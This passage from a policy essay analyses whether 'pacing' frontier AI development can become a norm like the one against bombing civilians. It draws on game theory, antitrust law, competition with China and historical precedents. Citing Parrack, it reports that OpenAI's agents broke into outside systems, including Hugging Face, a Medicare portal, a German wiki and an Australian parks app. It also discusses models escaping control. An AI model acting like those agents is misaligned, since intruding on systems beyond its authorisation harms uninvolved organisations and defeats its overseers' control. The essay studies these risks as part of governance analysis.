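Pacing is at the emergence stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme. It has a name, a growing number of proposals and active norm entrepreneurs, although, unusually, some of them run the companies the norm would restrain. It has not reached a cascade, which requires actors to adopt the behaviour. During the nine hours in September, each leader's endorsement of an essay made the next one easier, as in a cascade, but Altman was the only one of the three who promised to copy even the essay's first step.

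Pacing also lacks the specific rule that usually comes before a norm spreads widely. "Frontier developers should not improve their models too fast" specifies who must hold back but not how fast is too fast, so a developer can sincerely endorse it without ever finding itself in breach. Pachocki's limits would fix this if companies adopted them.

AI companies have moved further toward accepting outside scrutiny than toward limiting the speed of development. Two frontier developers have given outside evaluators access, and six companies have accepted dates for hiring auditors. Others can check whether the companies meet those dates and blame any that don't. Companies give up little by agreeing to scrutiny, which may be why they have accepted it sooner than a limit on speed.

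The best evidence that people had begun to expect restraint came from Anthropic's critics. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

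Jurkovich looks for this kind of blame, but it is less clear what the signers blamed Anthropic for. Some of them want AI to develop faster, and they presumably objected to the company urging caution without practising it. The statement would then be evidence of an older and much stronger norm, the one against hypocrisy. A developer that never endorsed pacing could race as hard as Anthropic without facing that charge.

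Anthropic announced the delay to its next model twelve days after the statement, but outsiders can't tell whether the criticism influenced the decision.

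## How far does the bombing case carry over to AI?

The bombing norm limits what air forces do with their aircraft. It has never limited which aircraft they build or how fast they improve them, and Baldwin's 1932 proposal to scrap the world's military aircraft was never adopted. Pacing would limit how fast companies build AI. The history of bombing is therefore a fairly good guide to restraint in using AI, a weaker one to restraint in releasing it, and a poor one to restraint in developing it.

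### Seven conditions compared

| Condition | Bombing civilians | AI use | AI release | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes, if outsiders can reach the site | Sometimes | Only after a harmful release | A few hacked organizations so far |
| A clear line | Don't aim at civilians, though armies dispute what counts as a military target | Clear for some uses, such as making biological weapons | Fairly clear if a company publishes its tests and thresholds | No agreed limit on speed |
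| Detectable breaches | The explosion is obvious, but the aim often isn't | Developers can monitor models they host, but not copies people download | Anyone can see a public release | Outsiders can't see a training run |
| A cheaper substitute | Guided bombs | Screening users' requests | Giving selected users access first | None proven |
| Number of actors | Every state with an air force | All developers and their users | A handful at the frontier, and more some months behind | The same handful, and those catching up |
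| Gain from cheating | Usually small | Some extra customers | Months of sales | Possibly a lasting lead |
| Law behind the norm | Treaties and an international court | Criminal law covers many of the harms | Mostly voluntary promises in the United States | No speed limit, and competition law may block agreements |

Conditions are most favorable for restraint on how AI is used. A rule against helping people make biological weapons protects the public from bodily harm, loses a company few customers, and is easy to apply to models that run on the company's own computers. That may be why screening for such requests spread between companies while a limit on how fast they move did not. Restraint on release is harder because every month of waiting means lost sales.

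AI development has hardly any visible victims. Anyone could see what the bombs had done to Guernica, but the harm from AI in development has mostly been break-ins. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several from the summer besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents turned a German software wiki into a message board for themselves, and got into a private Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of such activity. These incidents embarrassed the company, but Amodei mainly fears a more capable swarm that doesn't exist yet, and it is hard to shame anyone for a disaster that hasn't happened.

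An AI developer has more to gain from breaking a norm of restraint than an air force does. Pape found that killing civilians rarely forces a government to give in, so an air force that stops doing it loses little. A developer that slows down gives up better models, which are what its customers pay for. Since AI now helps to build its own successors, a small lead might also grow into a large one.

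AI companies have no equivalent of the guided bomb that would let them go at full speed safely, though Parrack thinks pacing might put a company at almost no disadvantage. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, so a company that paced itself might lose no time overall. If that were clearly true, companies would slow down out of self-interest and nobody would need a norm. The argument is more convincing for better containment than for a large cut in speed.

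The bombing norm protects people even if only some governments obey it, because a city that one air force spares survives even if another air force bombs civilians elsewhere. Slowing AI, by contrast, may protect hardly anyone unless all the leading developers join. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that if even one major developer defects, the world faces "almost as much risk" as before. The small number of frontier developers may still be an advantage, because a handful of companies is easier to watch than dozens of air forces.

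### What reputation and verification contribute

Invented numbers make it easier to analyse the prisoner's dilemma that keeps AI companies racing. Two firms each choose whether to hold back or race. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and its rival gets 5. Each firm therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races.

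Now suppose that customers, employees and governments punish a firm for racing alone, and that this costs it 2. Its payoff falls from 5 to 3. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a firm can expect

from holding back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
from racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least two-thirds. A reputational penalty of 2 therefore makes a promise worth keeping only for a firm that already trusts its rival to hold back. If each expects the other to race, both still race. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic essay that takes this position, saying the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did so "in a verifiable manner".

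Verification helps by exposing breaches, which can't be punished if they go undetected. If only half of all breaches come to light, the expected penalty for racing alone is 1, which leaves a payoff of 4, the same as when both firms hold back. A firm would then have to be certain that its rival will hold back for restraint to do even as well as racing.

Verification also lets the cautious firm respond. Suppose cheating does no harm to a firm's reputation, but the cautious firm discovers the breach a third of the way through the period and starts racing too. The cheat gets 5 for a third of the time and 2 for the rest, an average of 3. The cautious firm averages 1.3, instead of the 0 it would get if it never discovered the breach.

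| Arrangement | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff from holding back alone | How sure a firm must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation cost, no verification | 5 | 0 | Racing pays even if it is certain |
| Reputation cost of 2, half of breaches exposed | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Reputation cost of 2, every breach exposed | 3 | 0 | 67% |
| No reputation cost, rival responds after a third of the period | 3 | 1.3 | 40% |
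| Reputation cost of 2 and the same quick response | 1 | 1.3 | 18% |

In this example, quick verification helps more than reputation because it also limits what a trusting firm can lose. This holds only if the cautious firm can catch up. If a few months' lead in self-improving AI were permanent, the firm would discover the breach too late. As with the reciprocity that Morrow found in war, the punishment for a breach is that everyone stops showing restraint.

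In the example, nobody blames a firm for racing if its rival is racing too. Article 51(6) of the 1977 Protocol rules out that excuse for bombing civilians. If a firm always lost 2 for racing, two racing firms would each get 0, no more than a firm that held back alone. Holding back would then be the better choice if there were any chance that the rival would do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead written the excuse of a racing rival into their own policies.

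A third firm that stays outside the deal and always races makes restraint harder. Suppose it takes customers from either of the two firms only when that firm holds back. With a reputation penalty of 2, if the outsider takes 0.5 from each, the confidence each needs that the other will hold back rises from 67 to 80 percent. If it takes more than 1, both race even if they trust each other completely. An outsider that starts far behind takes little at first and more as it catches up, so a deal can work for a while and then collapse.

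More members also make a deal more fragile. If holding back benefits a firm only when everyone does it, and its five rivals decide independently, the firm must be about 92 percent sure that each rival will hold back to justify doing the same.

### Competition law and investors

Rival states can restrain themselves by treaty, as they eventually did with bombing, but rival companies that make the same kind of agreement may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. Felstead warns that a joint pause might be one of these, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

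Even if a court weighs benefits and harms in an antitrust case, it may not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A judge might treat a possible catastrophe differently, but few company lawyers would want to test this, because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

A pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, tell each other when a model fails a test, allow verification and accept penalties for leaving. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use each of these features to prove that an agreement existed. Firms therefore take a legal risk when they give each other the assurance that the example shows they need. As a partial solution, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses.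 Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

Six days after the leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the public endorsements were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

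American courts generally require evidence of an agreement to find illegal collusion, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. A norm that spreads because companies copy each other is therefore legally safer than a contract. It is also weaker, because the companies can't agree on a common test or penalty.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much wider request to Congress and regulators for an exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request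 a ruse.

Their suspicion has some basis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to antitrust experts, one of whom recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the authorities to publish guidance or to say in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. Either step would help companies discuss safety standards, but it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing them.

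Competition law obstructs a slowdown only if companies arrange it among themselves. Felstead explains that if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a good reason to ask for legislation.

Investors can oppose restraint even when it is legal. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and putting its potential market at $30 trillion. A company that has raised money on such expectations has to explain every delay. Legro's account of the RAF also suggests that a company that exists to build better models will probably keep finding reasons to build them, as the RAF kept finding reasons to bomb. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its six-week delay in November, but a year's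 delay would test their patience much more.

### China and the size of the lead

Amodei treats China like the firm outside the deal in the example when he limits any slowdown to the size of the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons. He says Chinese projects would run the risk of losing control of AI that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if they kept control, they could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

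Bauschard replies that "the lead" has no single meaning. One country may have the best model while the other has more drones, factories and engineers, and a slightly better model doesn't win a war by itself. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, whenever China comes up, that AI might escape human control, but this is unfair because the quoted passage mentions that risk. The first objection is stronger, because unless we know which lead matters, nobody can work out how far the United States could safely slow down.

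Parrack thinks the lead in computing power matters more than the lead in research. American developers are only a few months ahead in research, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good. The American lab could use some of this advantage for safety and still keep up.

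Computing power not used for research would also be useful. Suppose China has 1 unit, the United States has 9, and China uses half of its unit for research. If one American lab used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI for businesses and the armed forces, 17 times as much as China. Even if four American labs each used that amount, the United States would have 14 times as much left as China. Anthropic has itself called computing power the most important ingredient in frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with measuring the lead in months of research.

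Parrack's argument is the best answer to Amodei's limit, but it relies on keeping advanced chips out of China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington to do this in his essay and that the Chinese government reacted angrily. The chip controls that make it feasible for the United States to slow down alone also make it harder to persuade China to do the same. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Leicht and Singer think Beijing might change its mind if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

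Some Chinese developers reason much as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his own skills within a year, but writes that if he held up training, other companies' models "would develop all the same". He also wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to control it. Liu and Amodei disagree about what a good developer should do. A norm requires a shared answer to that question, and someone with Liu's views could think it wrong to withhold a model.

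This disagreement matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't screen what people ask the downloaded copies or withdraw them later. By contrast, a government that breaks the norm against bombing civilians doesn't give everyone else its bombers.

Slowing American companies might also slow the open models behind them. Developers can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, so their progress depends partly on the leader's. *America First* suggests that pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. If it is right, the United States could delay its own progress by longer than its present lead and still stay ahead.

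Milder kinds of restraint would barely affect the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the measures safety advocates demand would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 percent. That is a good reply to anyone who opposes audits because of China, but limiting the speed of AI development would set the country back much more.

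### Can a state make its restraint believable?

China also has to worry about what the United States would do with a large lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise would serve American interests, because a government that expected the threat might attack before the United States could carry it out.

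There are two proposed ways to make the promise credible. One is a costly signal, such as a public vow that would damage America's reputation if it broke its word. The other is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the threat very difficult or impossible to carry out. A guarantee would be more reassuring, but some methods depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Costly signals have two problems. A promise made today has to hold after AI has made the country that made it far more powerful, when breaking it may be worth much more. In the example with two firms, if the prize for racing alone rose from 5 to 10, a reputation penalty of 2 would deter neither firm, and the penalty would have to exceed 6. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

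The second problem is that governments change. The United States condemned the bombing of cities in 1939, when its bomber force was small, and burned Tokyo less than six years later. Companies change too, as Anthropic did when it replaced its policy, so a promise from either is stronger if someone else can enforce it.

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to make credible if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. It becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether AI can provide such power at all, because a modest reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. The United States made similar choices at times during the Cold War, when it arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable, though other arrangements might have been better for winning a war.

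Companies can't solve this problem alone. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. If the Chinese government still thinks this way, it will judge a promise from Anthropic partly by what it expects the US government to do.

### Other cases of restraint

Bombing is only one precedent, and people may remember too few of the others. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments and inventors have held back from promising technologies more often than most people suppose. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on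 Hiroshima, but it was never built. Such cases are easy to overlook because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace and people later assume it would never have worked.

The list makes it hard to claim that every useful technology is inevitable, but many of the cases have little to do with norms. England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries partly because investors wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Other projects ended because they were expensive or because officials quarrelled. Maas finds only a few cases in which treaties, public opinion or concern about risks seems to have been decisive. He also warns that the conditions that helped in the past are mostly weak or absent for AI. States found it easier to abandon technologies that needed years of work before they earned anything, whereas AI companies can sell each model while developing the next.

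The nuclear taboo is a poor precedent for pacing AI development because, like the bombing norm, it limits only the use of weapons. While the taboo was growing stronger, the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads. Some countries' decisions to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes are closer to restraint on development, but inspections, pressure from the great powers and American promises of protection strongly influenced those decisions.

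Chemical weapons show that a norm against using a weapon can extend to making it. The 1925 treaty banned only their use, and many of its members reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and storing them, and it lets inspectors into chemical plants, most of which make ordinary products. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, though Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. The biological weapons treaty of 1972 also banned development but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it.

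Both treaties support the case for putting evaluators inside AI companies before relying on any promise to slow down. Building restraint may also take patience, since 68 years passed between the two treaties on chemical weapons. Most armies had never found gas very useful, so giving it up was much easier than giving up better AI would be.

The pause on recombinant DNA in 1974–75 is the closest precedent, because scientists held back from research itself. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. No one is known to have broken the pause. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to risk. For some experiments, the precautions included using weakened bacteria that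 were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The American government soon made such rules a condition of its research grants.

The pause had nearly all the advantages that pacing lacks. It named specific experiments, so researchers knew what would count as a breach. The leading scientists belonged to a small community and depended on public money, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The pause lasted about seven months, and the weakened bacteria gave researchers a safer way to continue their work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but Felstead notes that no company paused.

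Aviation and nuclear power are a different kind of example. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that industry groups were key to improving safety in both. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. American airlines share reports of near misses so that each can learn from the others' mistakes.

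AI companies have a similar interest in one another's accidents, as the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face showed. But American electricity companies mostly served separate regions and had little to gain from a neighbour's caution. Both industries also had regulators who could close a reactor or ground an aircraft, so nobody had to rely on goodwill alone. Neither group asked its members to improve their products more slowly. Their example therefore supports the audits and shared standards that AI companies promised in 2026 much better than it supports limiting the pace of AI development.

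### Are weapons the wrong model?

The best argument against the comparison with weapons is that bombing civilians is a choice, whereas no developer chooses to lose control of its models. The bombing norm works by making people ashamed of choosing to bomb civilians. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody would violate a norm against intending such harm. The bombing norm is weakest against reckless but unintended harm, as at Minab, which is the kind of harm pacing is meant to prevent.

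Weapons also have few uses outside war, so a government that bans one gives up little of civilian value. AI may help to cure diseases as well as to design them, and often the same model could do both. Banning such models would mean losing their benefits, and banning only harmful uses wouldn't stop a model from escaping during training. On this view, AI companies are more like airlines or nuclear power stations, and governments should license them, inspect them and make them pay for accidents.

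This argument is right about accidents, but it doesn't address the race between countries. An American regulator can stop an American company from training a model but has no power over a Chinese company. Most experience in getting hostile governments to accept limits and check on each other comes from weapons treaties. The argument is also weaker for deliberate misuse, such as using AI to make biological weapons, where the comparison with weapons fits well.

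For accidents, the rule would have to be about how careful the developer was instead of what it intended. An airline can't excuse a crash by saying it never meant to hurt anyone, because investigators will ask how it maintained the aircraft and trained the crew. A developer whose agents broke into a hospital's computers would have to explain how it had tested and contained them or, if it couldn't do that, why it had continued training.
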